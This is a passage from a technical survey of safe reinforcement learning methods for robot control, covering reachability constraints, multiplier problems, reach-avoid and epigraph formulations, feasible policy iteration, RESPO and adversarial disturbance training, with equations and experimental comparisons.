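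The choice of baselines makes it hard to tell which part of RCRL caused the improvement. The comparison with barrier functions and safety indices is cleaner, because these baselines also had multiplier networks and differed mainly in the constraint. However, Yu and colleagues list only one setting for each of these hand-tuned baselines. The comparison with a single multiplier changes both the safety measure and the number of multipliers. *Feasible Actor-Critic* would have separated these two effects, since it combines state-wise multipliers with an ordinary cumulative cost, but it wasn't among the baselines. Given how much that method had reduced dangerous episodes the year before, the state-wise multiplier may account for a good part of RCRL's improvement.

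Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL aims for safety after training, not during it. The agent commits more violations early in training because it explores up to the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside. These violations are visible in the curves for both the quadrotor and Safety Gym. Yu and colleagues suggest learning a model of the dynamics as one way to make exploration safer.

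### A rerun in 2026

Li and colleagues tested RAC again as a baseline for their own method, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot should move fast without exceeding a speed limit. They trained it for a million steps with each of five random seeds. On the HalfCheetah robot, RAC exceeded the limit on an average of 392 steps per episode, with a standard deviation of 536. Two of the five runs broke the limit at almost every step, and the mean and standard deviation are consistent with about 980 violations per episode in those runs and hardly any in the other three. On the Swimmer robot, RAC averaged 14.5 violations, with a standard deviation of 28.4. Their own method averaged 0.0 violations on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Swimmer.

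The average reward on HalfCheetah was 5,014, about twice that of the safer methods, with a standard deviation of 3,781. In the two failed runs, the agent probably learned to run fast and ignore the limit, perhaps because the multiplier grew too slowly to outweigh the reward. Li and colleagues ran RAC in their own set-up to compare it with a competing method, so better settings might have prevented the failures. Still, a speed limit is among the easiest constraints to learn, because the robot can slow down within a few steps and the critic doesn't need to predict far ahead.

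## Other ways to put reward and safety in one policy

The two failed RAC runs on HalfCheetah illustrate how hard it is in general to find the right multiplier, or weight on safety, while the policy keeps changing. Several methods combine reward and safety without setting such a weight.

### What goes wrong with multipliers

Training with a multiplier can oscillate, because the multiplier reacts to violations only after they occur. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds that this approach doesn't guarantee the reward or safety of intermediate policies during training.

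A second problem is saturation. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) analyses it for a CMDP with a budget of zero, where the multiplier $\lambda$ can never fall. The safety part of the policy's gradient grows in proportion to $\lambda$, which eventually destabilizes training. Dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ keeps the gradient bounded but shrinks the task's share of it, to 1% at $\lambda=99$. Controlling $\lambda$ with a PID rule didn't help, because its three coefficients only changed how fast $\lambda$ rose. RCRL largely confines the growth of $\lambda$ to states from which no policy can stay safe.

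The third problem is that the two gradients can conflict. Near a wall, the reward gradient may push the policy towards speeding up and the safety gradient towards braking. A weighted sum gives a compromise that depends on the current weight, and Rao and colleagues note that such conflicts frequently destabilize learning. The alternatives below instead use a maximum, a minimum or a feasibility test to determine which objective applies in a given state.

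### Tasks that end at a target

If the task is to reach a set of states, such as a landing pad, a single value can express both the task and the constraint. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use a *target margin* $g(s)$, which is at or below 0 inside the target and positive outside it. An attempt succeeds if the agent is in the target at some step $\tau$ and $h$ has stayed at or below 0 until then. The *reach-avoid value* is therefore

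$$V(s)=\min_\pi\,\min_{\tau}\,\max\Big\{g(s_\tau),\;\max_{t\le\tau}h(s_t)\Big\}$$

and it is at or below 0 exactly when some policy can reach the target without failing first. Its Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\;\min\{g(s),\,\min_a V(s')\}\big\}$$

The inner minimum takes the better of two outcomes, stopping in the current state or continuing. The outer maximum overrides both if that state is a failure.

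Like the plain safety equation, this one isn't a contraction, and Hsu and colleagues fix it by discounting:

$$V_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\max\{g(s),h(s)\}+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\;\min\{g(s),\,\min_a V_\gamma(s')\}\big\}$$

The episode ends now with probability $1-\gamma$, and the agent then succeeds only if it is already in the target. The true value never exceeds $\max\{g(s),h(s)\}$, so discounting can only raise it, and success looks impossible from some states where the agent could succeed. Discounting has the opposite effect in the safety-only equation, where it makes some states look safe even though the agent cannot avoid a violation from them.

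For example, suppose the path to the target is safe, with $h=-1$ throughout, and $g$ is $+1$ until the agent arrives and $-1$ in the target. At $k$ steps from the target, the value is $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is positive from 69 steps away, so the target is wrongly classified as out of reach. The safety-only critic stops detecting a crash at the same distance. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the set of states classified as successful grows with $\gamma$, never includes a state outside the true set, and approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

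This set differs from the overlap between the states that can reach the target and those that can stay safe. It excludes states where a robot can stay safe on its own side of a hazard but can reach the target only by crossing the hazard. It can also include states from which failure is unavoidable after arrival, because the constraint ends there. So and Fan show a related problem with a double integrator whose target is a position at any speed. The controller that reaches the target fastest passes through it and then swings back and forth forever. A designer who needs safety after arrival can shrink the target to states that also lie in the largest feasible set. For tasks with a fixed end time and a known model, Hirsch and colleagues show how to chain two tasks exactly by using the value function of the later task as the end condition of the earlier one.

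The guarantee against false successes applies to exact values, but the networks in the experiments did produce false successes. Hsu and colleagues count a false success when the network predicts success but the learned policy fails in simulation, so the rates reflect mistakes by the policy as well as the network. For a simulated car with constant speed, they report rates of 6.6% and 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. The rate was 20% for a lunar lander with six state variables and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. For the single car, simulating the learned policy from each state and using the outcome instead of the network's prediction reduced the rate to zero, but this check requires an accurate simulator.

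Reach-avoid values also don't measure how efficiently the agent reaches the target, so a short, efficient route and a long, wasteful one have the same value if both succeed with the same margin.

### A budget for the task

So and Fan's method, *EFPPO*, handles tasks in which the agent should also keep a running cost low, such as its distance from a target altitude. Let $\ell(s)\ge 0$ be this task cost. EFPPO gives the agent a budget $z$ for the total and asks whether it can stay safe within that budget:

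$$\tilde V(s,z)=\min_\pi\,\max\Big\{\max_t h(s_t),\;\sum_t\ell(s_t)-z\Big\}$$

This value is at or below 0 exactly when some policy stays safe and has a cost of at most $z$. The smallest budget $z$ that meets this condition is therefore the lowest cost of any safe policy. In optimization, this rewriting is called the *epigraph form*.

Suppose a robot can take a short route with a cost of 3 that crosses a hazard, where the worst $h$ is 0.5, or a long route with a cost of 5 and a worst $h$ of $-0.2$. With a budget of 4, the short route scores $\max\{0.5,-1\}=0.5$ and the long one $\max\{-0.2,1\}=1$. The robot takes the short route because its score is lower, but that score is positive, so the budget is too small. With a budget of 5, the long route scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.5, so the robot takes the long route. The search therefore returns 5, the cost of the safe route.

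The agent carries its remaining budget as part of the state:

$$\tilde V(s,z)=\min_a\max\{h(s),\;\tilde V(s',\,z-\ell(s))\}$$

Sootla and colleagues also add a budget to the state, but the designer sets theirs, and it limits harm rather than task cost. Here the algorithm has to find the budget $z$. Changing $z$ affects which term of the maximum is active but not the size of that term's gradient, so a large budget doesn't destabilize training the way a large multiplier does. In a state where a violation is unavoidable, no budget is sufficient, but a large one makes the policy minimize the worst violation.

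EFPPO works in four steps:

1. Start episodes from random states with random budgets between 0 and an estimated upper limit, and train a policy $\pi(s,z)$ with a version of PPO adapted to the new value.
2. Fix the policy to its most likely action in each state, and retrain the value network for this deterministic policy.
3. For many sampled states, find the smallest budget with $\tilde V\le 0$ by repeatedly halving the search interval, and train another network to predict this budget from the state.
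4. When deployed, look up the predicted budget and act with $\pi(s,z)$.

The method needs deterministic dynamics, an upper limit on the task cost, and a simulator that can start from any state. The cost limit is easier to guess than a multiplier because it has the same units as the cost. So and Fan discount the total cost slightly to keep it finite.

EFPPO was tested on two demanding tasks. In one, a one-legged hopping robot with 12 state variables had to settle at a given position without falling over. In the other, a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables had to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet inside a corridor 400 feet wide. The table gives the share of test episodes that stayed safe and the share that stayed at the target for the last 50 steps.

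| Method | Hopper, safe | Hopper, settled | F-16, safe | F-16, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFPPO | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| PPO, PID-controlled multiplier | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| PPO, fixed penalty of 1 | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |

Some starting states may have been unsafe under any policy, so a perfect safety score may have been impossible. On the F-16, the multiplier method was as safe as EFPPO but almost never completed the task, as one would expect if a saturated multiplier had made the task cost negligible by comparison. EFPPO's advantage is much smaller on easy problems. On a double integrator, both methods always stayed safe and reached the target, and EFPPO's cost was only 2% lower.

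The predicted budget is a weak point. With a fixed budget of 1.8, the F-16 stayed safe in 86% of episodes, but it settled in only 2%. The full method had a lower safety rate, which So and Fan attribute to small errors in the budget network. In the two-route example, a budget of 4.4 instead of 5 sends the robot through the hazard. Adding a margin to the prediction would be sensible, because an underestimate can make the robot unsafe, while an overestimate reduces performance.

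Later work combines a target with a running cost, as when a robot must reach a goal using little energy. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) points out that a weighted sum of the objectives doesn't directly minimize cost among the policies that succeed. In simulated robot tasks, its reachability-based method reached the goal about as often as existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the problem to random dynamics, using a value that gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

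### Growing the feasible set one policy at a time

Policy iteration is a classical algorithm that alternates between computing a policy's value and switching to better actions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a step that identifies the current policy's feasible set. The next policy then follows a different rule on each side of the boundary:

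- Inside the set, it takes the action with the highest reward value among those that keep the next state in the set.
- Outside the set, it ignores reward and takes the action that leads to the safest next state.

The set can't shrink under this rule, because the new policy never leaves it.

The car that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² shows how the set grows. At 20 m/s, a gap of 30 metres lies outside its feasible set. There the new policy picks the safest action, full braking at 8 m/s². When the car has slowed to about 9 m/s, it has 10 metres left, enough to stop even at 4 m/s². It is now in the old feasible set, so the new set includes the starting state of 20 m/s and 30 metres.

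With exact values, each policy is safe in every state where the previous one was, which no multiplier method guarantees. Yang and colleagues also show that the reward value never falls and that the policies converge to the best safe policy at a geometric rate. In their experiments, the method had no safety violations on low-dimensional tasks.

Qin and colleagues add a target to this scheme, because an agent can waste much of its training in states that are safe but lead nowhere. Their function depends on what the policy $\pi$ reaches first. In the sign convention used here, it is

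$$F^{\pi}(s)=\begin{cases}-\gamma^{N_g}&\text{if it reaches the target first, after } N_g \text{ steps}\\ \;\;\,\gamma^{N_c}&\text{if it fails first, after } N_c \text{ steps}\\ \;\;\,0&\text{if it never does either}\end{cases}$$

The update sets $F$ to $-1$ in the target, to $+1$ at a failure, and to $\gamma F(s')$ elsewhere, so the update is a contraction. Where $F$ is negative, the new policy maximizes reward while keeping $F(s')$ negative. Everywhere else, it minimizes $F(s')$.

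Qin and colleagues prove that this region never shrinks in a deterministic system, but the proof needs the extra assumption that the improved policy reaches the target at least as soon as the old one. This assumption is needed because a policy can stay in the region without ever reaching the target. For example, if a robot earns reward for standing on a certain spot in the region, the new policy may keep it there forever. Every constraint on the next state still holds, because the old policy could have reached the target from that spot. The assumption is reasonable when the reward favours quick arrival, but it may fail otherwise.

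The target made learning much faster in two control tasks. In a car-following task, a feasible region first appeared after 75,000 iterations with Yang and colleagues' method and by 5,000 with the new one. For a quadrotor, the figures were 150,000 and 5,000. Both methods eventually reached the best cost and return in these tasks. In four Safety Gym tasks, the new method's violations fell to nearly zero, while those of SAC with a single multiplier either stayed above zero or fluctuated severely. Qin and colleagues say the method works best when the task has an obvious target. Car following has none, so they had to design one by hand, and performance depends on that design.

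### Capping the task value with the safety value

Rao and colleagues combine the two objectives in the critic. Their *joint Bellman operator* trains a value $Q(s,a)$ that rises with expected reward but can't exceed a limit set by the safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$. Without disturbances, and in the sign convention used here, the equation is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\,-Kh(s)\}+\gamma\min\big\{r(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\;-K\,Q_h(s,a)\big\}$$

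The policy takes the action with the highest $Q$, and $Q_h$ predicts the worst future $h$ under that policy. The number $K$ converts safety margins into units of reward. Where neither minimum limits the reward, the equation reduces to the ordinary update $r+\gamma\max Q$.

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and $K=1{,}000$. An action with $Q_h=+0.5$ leads to failure, and the cap limits its joint value to at most $-495$, however much reward it earns. Safe actions have values of at least 0, so the policy prefers them. But the cap can also limit a safe action's value. If the margin along its path shrinks to 0.05, the cap is 50, and the agent can't distinguish a future return of 60 from one of 100.

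A larger $K$ removes this distortion. If every safe policy keeps a margin of at least $\delta$, Rao and colleagues prove that a sufficient value is

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. In the example, with $\delta=0.05$, this gives 2,020. As $\delta$ approaches zero, $K^*$ goes to infinity. In a continuous system the margin can fall to zero at the boundary of the largest feasible set, and then no finite $K$ meets the condition.

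The two critics depend on each other, because $Q_h$ evaluates the policy derived from $Q$, and $Q_h$ limits $Q$. Each update is a contraction if the other critic stays fixed, but a small change in $Q$ can switch the best action and change $Q_h$ abruptly. The convergence proof therefore relies on the safety critic $Q_h$ learning much faster than the joint critic $Q$. Its conclusion is that the learned policy is safe against every disturbance and earns the most reward of any safe policy.

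This theorem covers finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and has two other demanding conditions. Learning must end up close to a set of values whose policy is already safe, so the result is local. The safety critic must also assign a clearly unsafe value to at least one possible outcome of every action that can leave the largest feasible set. Rao and colleagues assume this and explain why they can't derive it. Because their critic uses the discounted safety equation, the assumption can fail when the crash is far enough in the future.

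In an exact test on a double integrator with 60,379 discrete states, the joint policy's value depended heavily on $K$. The mass had to stay within 1 of the centre but earned reward for approaching 1.2. With $K=20{,}000$, the joint policy matched the best safe policy. With $K=10{,}000$, its value fell short by 0.54 on average, and with $K=1{,}000$ by 5.6. A much simpler method computes the reward and safety values separately, then takes the action with the highest reward value among those the safety values allow. It fell short by only 0.30. None of these policies ever failed, so setting $K$ too small reduced reward but did not make the policy unsafe.

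For larger problems, Rao and colleagues built *JointSAC*, which replaces the tables with neural networks and trains the policy against an adversary that pushes the robot's torso. They tested it in 11 simulated environments, three where a robot must not fall over and eight where it must obey a speed limit. They trained it with five random seeds per environment and ran 300 test episodes for each.

JointSAC's highest mean cost in any environment was 0.03 per episode, on the hopping robot. Its mean reward there was 3,267. A safety filter, which overrides a separately trained task policy near the boundary, had no violations in this test but had a mean reward of only 1,170. If each fall adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, JointSAC's hopper fell in about 3% of episodes. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.08, which is possible only if nearly all the falls came from one of the five training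 runs. In that run, the hopper would have fallen in about one episode in six.

The other baselines were PPO and SAC with a single multiplier, and a method that projects each policy update back onto the constraint. In five environments, at least one multiplier method earned more reward than JointSAC. In one of these, a pendulum-balancing task, SAC with a multiplier earned 1,000 against JointSAC's 999.4 and had no violations. In the other four, the multiplier methods that earned more had mean costs between 0.12 and 153. On the two-legged Walker2d, for example, PPO with a multiplier earned 3,963 against JointSAC's 2,870 but had a mean cost of 0.25.

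Rao and colleagues also trained these three baselines with adversaries. The adversaries used the same kind of disturbance, but each learned to attack the objective of the method it was paired with. It is unclear whether the safety filter and its task policy were trained this way, so part of JointSAC's large advantage over the filter may come from a difference in training. The choice of $K$ also favours JointSAC, because they picked the largest value for each environment that caused no violations or instability. The chosen values ranged from 200 to 1,200. Larger values generally earned more reward but made training unstable on Walker2d. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict safety guarantee no longer holds once networks approximate the value functions.

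### A policy that can choose between separate safe actions

Even with perfect critics, the form of the policy can cause failures. Most of the methods above use a network that outputs one preferred action, and add random variation to it during training. If a drone can pass a pillar on either side, its safe actions form two separate groups, and the varied action can fall in the gap between them.

*Safe Score Matching*, the method that Li and colleagues tested against RAC, uses a *diffusion policy*. This policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over several small steps, five in their tests. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can represent both routes. With exact critics, the distribution it should learn is

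$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}\;\text{ if } Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{in feasible states}\\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & \text{in doomed states}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is the reward critic and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy prefers the best actions. In a feasible state, the policy chooses among safe actions and favours those with more reward. In a doomed state, it favours actions with a smaller worst violation.

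During training, the algorithm takes a stored action, adds noise and checks the safety critic. If the state is feasible and the noisy action is safe, the network learns to move the action in the direction that raises $Q$. If the state is infeasible, the network learns to move the action in the direction that lowers $Q_h$. The network therefore never has to follow a weighted sum of the two gradients. It learns these directions by ordinary regression, which takes less computation than differentiating through all five steps.

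To decide whether a state is feasible, the algorithm needs the lowest $Q_h$ over all actions. It estimates this by checking one action from the policy and several random variations of it. This limited search can miss a safe action and wrongly treat a feasible state as infeasible, but it can treat an infeasible state as feasible only if the critic is wrong. On a quadrotor with nine state variables, raising the number of candidate actions from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but left the quadrotor farther from its target.

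An error in the critic can cause the policy to accept unsafe actions. If the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, requiring $Q_h\le-\varepsilon$ instead of $Q_h\le 0$ excludes every unsafe action. Li and colleagues proved this but kept the threshold at zero in their experiments because nobody knows a reliable $\varepsilon$ for a learned critic.

On a 16-variable version of the F-16 task, Safe Score Matching settled the aircraft most often, and EFPPO classified more unsafe starting states as safe. On a quadrotor that follows a circle close to its altitude limits, Safe Score Matching had the lowest tracking error but recognized the fewest states as safe. RESPO, the RCRL successor that uses total cost outside the feasible set, recognized more states as safe and was right more often.

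With a speed limit on HalfCheetah, Safe Score Matching earned a reward of 2,754 with almost no violations. RESPO earned 2,323 with 8.4 violations per episode, and two methods trained to a budget of 25 earned 2,631 and 2,695 with 28 and 42 violations. Some of the improvement probably comes from the diffusion policy. In a navigation task without the reachability rule, a diffusion policy earned more reward and had a lower cost than an ordinary policy under the same constraint on expected cost.

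### What each method needs and guarantees

All of these methods need a margin $h$ and enough of the state to predict failure, but none needs equations for the dynamics.

| Method | What else it needs | What it guarantees with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid value | A target set and its margin | No false successes, and safety until arrival |
| Epigraph form | Deterministic dynamics, varied starting states and an upper limit on task cost | The lowest-cost safe policy, if the search finds the best policy for each budget |
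| Feasible policy iteration | A way to identify each policy's feasible set | A feasible set that never shrinks and a reward value that never falls |
| Feasible reachable policy iteration | Deterministic dynamics, a target, and a reward that doesn't delay arrival | The same, for states that can safely reach the target |
| Joint Bellman operator | A large $K$, a safety critic that detects every unsafe action, and learning that gets close to a safe policy | The most reward of any safe policy |
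| Safe Score Matching | Deterministic dynamics and a bound on the critic's error | The right target for each policy update, but not convergence |

Feasible policy iteration has the most useful guarantee for training because it covers every intermediate policy. The joint operator has a stronger guarantee for the final result but requires the strongest assumptions. For a task with a clear target, the reach-avoid value is the simplest choice, and its discounting errors are conservative. JointSAC and Safe Score Matching use the discounted safety equation, so their critics can miss a distant crash.

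None of these guarantees holds once the methods use neural networks, and the experiments don't show how the methods rank. For example, Rao et al. and Li et al. both used HalfCheetah with a speed limit, but only JointSAC had to withstand an adversary. Its lower rewards of 1,783 and 2,238 in two versions of the task therefore don't show that it is the weaker method.

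## Random dynamics and worst-case disturbances

Many of the guarantees above assume that the state and action determine the next state. Noise breaks this assumption and makes "never fail" hard to define. The best policy in the earlier example has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step. It therefore fails in about 63% of 10,000-step runs, and this share approaches 100% as the runs get longer.

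With unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, the feasible set can be empty. Suppose a heating controller must keep a room between 17.5 and 22 °C, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 °C changes the temperature at each step. From the middle of the range, the noise must exceed nine standard deviations to push the temperature outside the range in one step. This is extremely unlikely but possible, so no state is safe with certainty. The reward then drops out of the RCRL objective in every state, and the agent only minimizes its worst violation.

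A designer can weaken the requirement by limiting the probability of failure, or by demanding safety only against disturbances up to a chosen size.

### The probability of ever failing

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, work with the probability that a policy fails at any point within $N$ steps:

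$$p^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le t\le N}\mathbf 1\{h(s_t)>0\}\Big]$$

Along one trajectory, the maximum is 1 if the system ever fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over all trajectories is the probability of failure. The lowest probability that any policy can achieve follows from a backward recursion. At the last step, $p_N(s)=\mathbf 1\{h(s)>0\}$. Before that,

$$p_k(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1\{h(s)>0\},\;\min_a\mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1}(s')\,]\big\}$$

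The states with $p_0(s)\le\varepsilon$ take the place of the largest feasible set.

The heating controller comes from a worked example by Abate and colleagues, in which only one of two rooms can be heated at a time. It is 6 °C outside, and the run lasts 60 steps of ten minutes. A command to switch has no effect one time in ten and selects the wrong setting one time in ten. They computed the safe sets for required safety probabilities from 50% to 97%. The sets shrink as the required probability rises, and they are lopsided because both rooms tend to cool down. The best action can depend on the time left, but it changes noticeably only in the last few steps.

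This calculation needs a known distribution of next states and, like other grid methods, few dimensions. *RECREG* (2026) instead learns the probability from experience, with a separate value function for each step of the horizon, and compares the result with a risk threshold.

### Why the cost has to be yes or no

The recursion takes the average inside the maximum. This is correct for a cost of 0 or 1. If the current state is a failure, the maximum is 1 whatever happens next. Otherwise, the maximum depends only on future states.

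With a signed margin, it matters whether the expectation is taken before or after the maximum. Suppose $h$ is $-1$ now. At the next step, the system crashes with probability 0.2, giving $h=+1$, and otherwise moves to a state where $h$ stays at $-3$. The worst $h$ is $+1$ if it crashes and $-1$ if it doesn't, so the expected worst value is $-0.6$. The recursion instead takes the expectation first and gives $\max\{-1,\;0.2\cdot 1-0.8\cdot 3\}=-1$. It can only underestimate the expected worst value, so its errors make states look safer than they are. Even the correct value of $-0.6$ is negative, so the state looks safe although the system crashes one time in five. With a cost of 0 or 1 instead of a signed margin, both calculations give 0.2, the probability of a crash.

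When the next state is random, Rao and colleagues average the signed safety margins over the possible next states. Their safety critic can therefore miss a rare failure caused by randomness that their adversary doesn't control.

### The RESPO objective

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the failure probability into policy training. Their method, RESPO, also uses the discounted total cost of violations:

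$$V_c^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t)\Big],\qquad c(s)=\max\{h(s),0\}$$

This total is zero exactly where the policy never fails. Let $p^*(s)$ be the failure probability of the policy with the lowest total cost. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\big[(1-p^*(s))\,V^{\pi}(s)-p^*(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

subject to $V_c^{\pi}(s)=0$ with probability $1-p^*(s)$ at every starting state. In a deterministic system, $p^*$ is 0 or 1, and this is the RCRL problem with total cost in place of the worst violation. In a random one, a state with a 10% failure probability counts as nine-tenths feasible.

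Taken literally, the constraint makes little sense. $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is already an average, so it isn't zero "with some probability", and no policy can bring it to zero where $p^*(s)$ is positive. The training objective is clearer:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\hat p(s))\,(-V^{\pi}(s)+\lambda V_c^{\pi}(s))+\hat p(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is a network that estimates $p^*$. The weight on cost relative to reward is $\lambda+\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. The second term is 0.11 at $\hat p=0.1$, 1 at 0.5 and 99 at 0.99. Because $\hat p(s)$ makes the weight depend on the state, RESPO uses a single number for $\lambda$ and doesn't need a multiplier network.

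The network learns from the target $\max\{\mathbf 1\{h(s)>0\},\,\gamma\hat p(s')\}$. As with the safety critics above, discounting gives distant failures too little weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, an inevitable crash 100 steps away gives $\hat p\approx0.37$, so the state counts as mostly feasible.

This target gives the failure probability of the policy in use, not of the safest one. Ganai and colleagues argue that the two probabilities converge during training. Where $\hat p$ is high, the policy mostly minimizes cost. If such a state is feasible, the policy learns to avoid failure from it, and $\hat p$ falls. Where $\hat p$ is low, a large $\lambda$ keeps the policy safe. For this to work, the policy must update faster than $\hat p$, and $\hat p$ faster than $\lambda$. They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy under assumptions close to those of the RCRL theorem, including finitely many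 states and actions. The policy's failure probability matches that of the safest policy only as the cap on $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

"Safest" here means having the lowest expected cost, not the lowest chance of a violation. If one route has a 1% chance of a violation with cost 100 and another has a 50% chance of a violation with cost 1, the expected costs are 1 and 0.5. RESPO therefore treats the second route as safest and sets $p^*$ to 0.5.

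Another difficulty is that $\lambda$ can't fall, just as it can't in a CMDP with a zero budget. States with $\hat p$ near 1 hardly raise it, so a few starting states where failure is almost certain do little harm. But the method is meant for noisy systems, and if every state in one has an unavoidable failure probability of 1%, each update still raises $\lambda$ at 99% of the full rate. In the experiments, a learning rate that declines to zero limits the rise.

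### Total cost and the way back to safety

Ganai and colleagues object to measuring safety by the worst violation because it gives a weak training signal. If the agent improves its behaviour without changing the worst violation, the safety value of every state before that violation stays the same, whereas total cost falls with each such improvement.

RESPO minimises the total violation, which can make the worst violation larger. Suppose a robot can leave a forbidden zone in one step at a depth of 2 metres or in ten steps at a depth of 0.5 metres. Ignoring the discount, the violations add up to 2 and 5, so RESPO takes the deeper route. If the damage depends on the worst moment, as with pressure in a tank, RCRL has the better objective.

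The main argument for total cost is that it brings the agent back into the feasible set. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and some policy can reach its feasible set in $m$ steps. If no violation costs more than $c_{\max}$, getting there costs at most

$$c_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{m}}{1-\gamma}\;\le\; m\,c_{\max}$$

An agent that never gets there must keep violating the constraint. If each violation costs at least $c_{\min}$ and at most $w$ steps pass between violations, the total is at least

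$$c_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^{w}}{1-\gamma^{w}}$$

This grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the cost of returning stays below $m\,c_{\max}$. The lowest-cost policy therefore returns when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

The discount factor $\gamma$ may need to be very close to 1. Suppose an agent can either leave for good, incurring a cost of 1 on each of ten steps, or stay and incur a cost of 1 on every twentieth step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the discounted cost is 9.6 for leaving and 4.5 for staying, so the agent stays. Leaving has the lower cost only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.995.

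The proof also needs a smallest possible violation, which a continuous $h$ doesn't have. If each violation is half as large as the one before, infinitely many of them have a finite total. The proof also assumes that $w$ is finite. With finitely many states, $w$ is finite because a deterministic policy eventually repeats itself, but in a continuous space the gaps between violations could keep growing. Ganai and colleagues give no such result for random dynamics.

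The RESPO paper illustrates the argument on the double integrator, starting from a state that is within the limits but from which a violation is unavoidable. The RESPO agent returns to the feasible set and the RCRL agent doesn't. However, the paper sets the cost to 1 everywhere outside the limits, so the worst violation from such a state is the same whatever the agent does. With the usual margin as the cost, RCRL would at least have favored braking, because braking reduces the overshoot.

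### The 2023 experiments

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with eight other methods on six simulated tasks, training each for nine million steps with five random seeds. The other methods included RCRL, *Feasible Actor-Critic* with a budget of zero, a barrier function, PPO with a single multiplier, and unconstrained PPO. They reported the results as learning curves.

RESPO usually earned the most reward of the constrained methods. It had no violations on HalfCheetah, where the robot must not run too far backwards, and almost none in two PyBullet tasks, a ball with a speed limit and a drone flying in a circle. Its violations in the two Safety Gym tasks were low but not zero. RCRL earned slightly more reward when a Point robot had to press buttons, but with over three times as many violations. PPO with a multiplier earned more on the drone task, also with more violations.

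A variant that kept $\hat p$ but used the maximum violation instead of the sum had very high costs, so using the sum does seem to matter. A single multiplier with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. The method is sensitive to the learning rate of $\hat p$. Raising or lowering it by a factor of 10 roughly halved the reward, and a factor of 100 reduced the reward to nearly zero.

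In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls, keep at least 0.5 metres apart, and preferably stay within 0.8 metres of each other. RESPO used a separate $\hat p$ for each of the first two constraints and nested them so that avoiding the walls took priority. In the plotted runs, its drones avoided the walls but briefly came too close together, while drones controlled by three other methods hit a wall.

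These results provide less evidence about random dynamics than the theory suggests. Ganai and colleagues describe adding noise to the dynamics only in the drone-circle task, at 5% per step. They also do not compare $\hat p(s)$ with the actual frequency of failure, a comparison anyone would need before using it as a probability.

### A game against the worst disturbance

The other approach gives up on probabilities. The next state is $s'=f(s,a,d)$, where the disturbance $d$ can take any value in a bounded set $D$, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst one. The safety value then satisfies

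$$V(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\;\min_{a}\max_{d\in D}V(f(s,a,d))\big\}$$

In the worst-case setting, an opponent chooses the disturbance after seeing the agent's action. A state is safe only if there is a policy that keeps the system out of the failure set whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a disturbance can add up to 0.25 to the double integrator's acceleration in either direction. Braking at 0.5 then decelerates the mass at only 0.25 in the worst case, so the stopping distance doubles and the boundary moves from $x_1+x_2^2=5$ to $x_1+2x_2^2=5$. The area of the feasible set falls from about 42 to 30. If the disturbance can reach 0.5, it can cancel the braking completely and no state is safe.

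Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, learn an approximate solution by training a controller and an adversary against each other in simulation. The critic $Q(s,a,d)$ takes the disturbance as an input and learns from a discounted version of the equation. Training works as follows:

1. Train a controller without disturbances, then train an adversary to defeat it.
2. At the start of each episode, choose an opponent from a list of saved adversaries, favouring those with the most wins.
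3. Update the critic and the current adversary at every training step, but the controller only at every $\tau$-th step. The adversary can then adapt to the controller, which preserves its advantage of moving second.
4. From time to time, play the saved controllers and adversaries against each other and keep the best of each.

The list of past opponents makes it harder for the controller to specialize against a single adversary.

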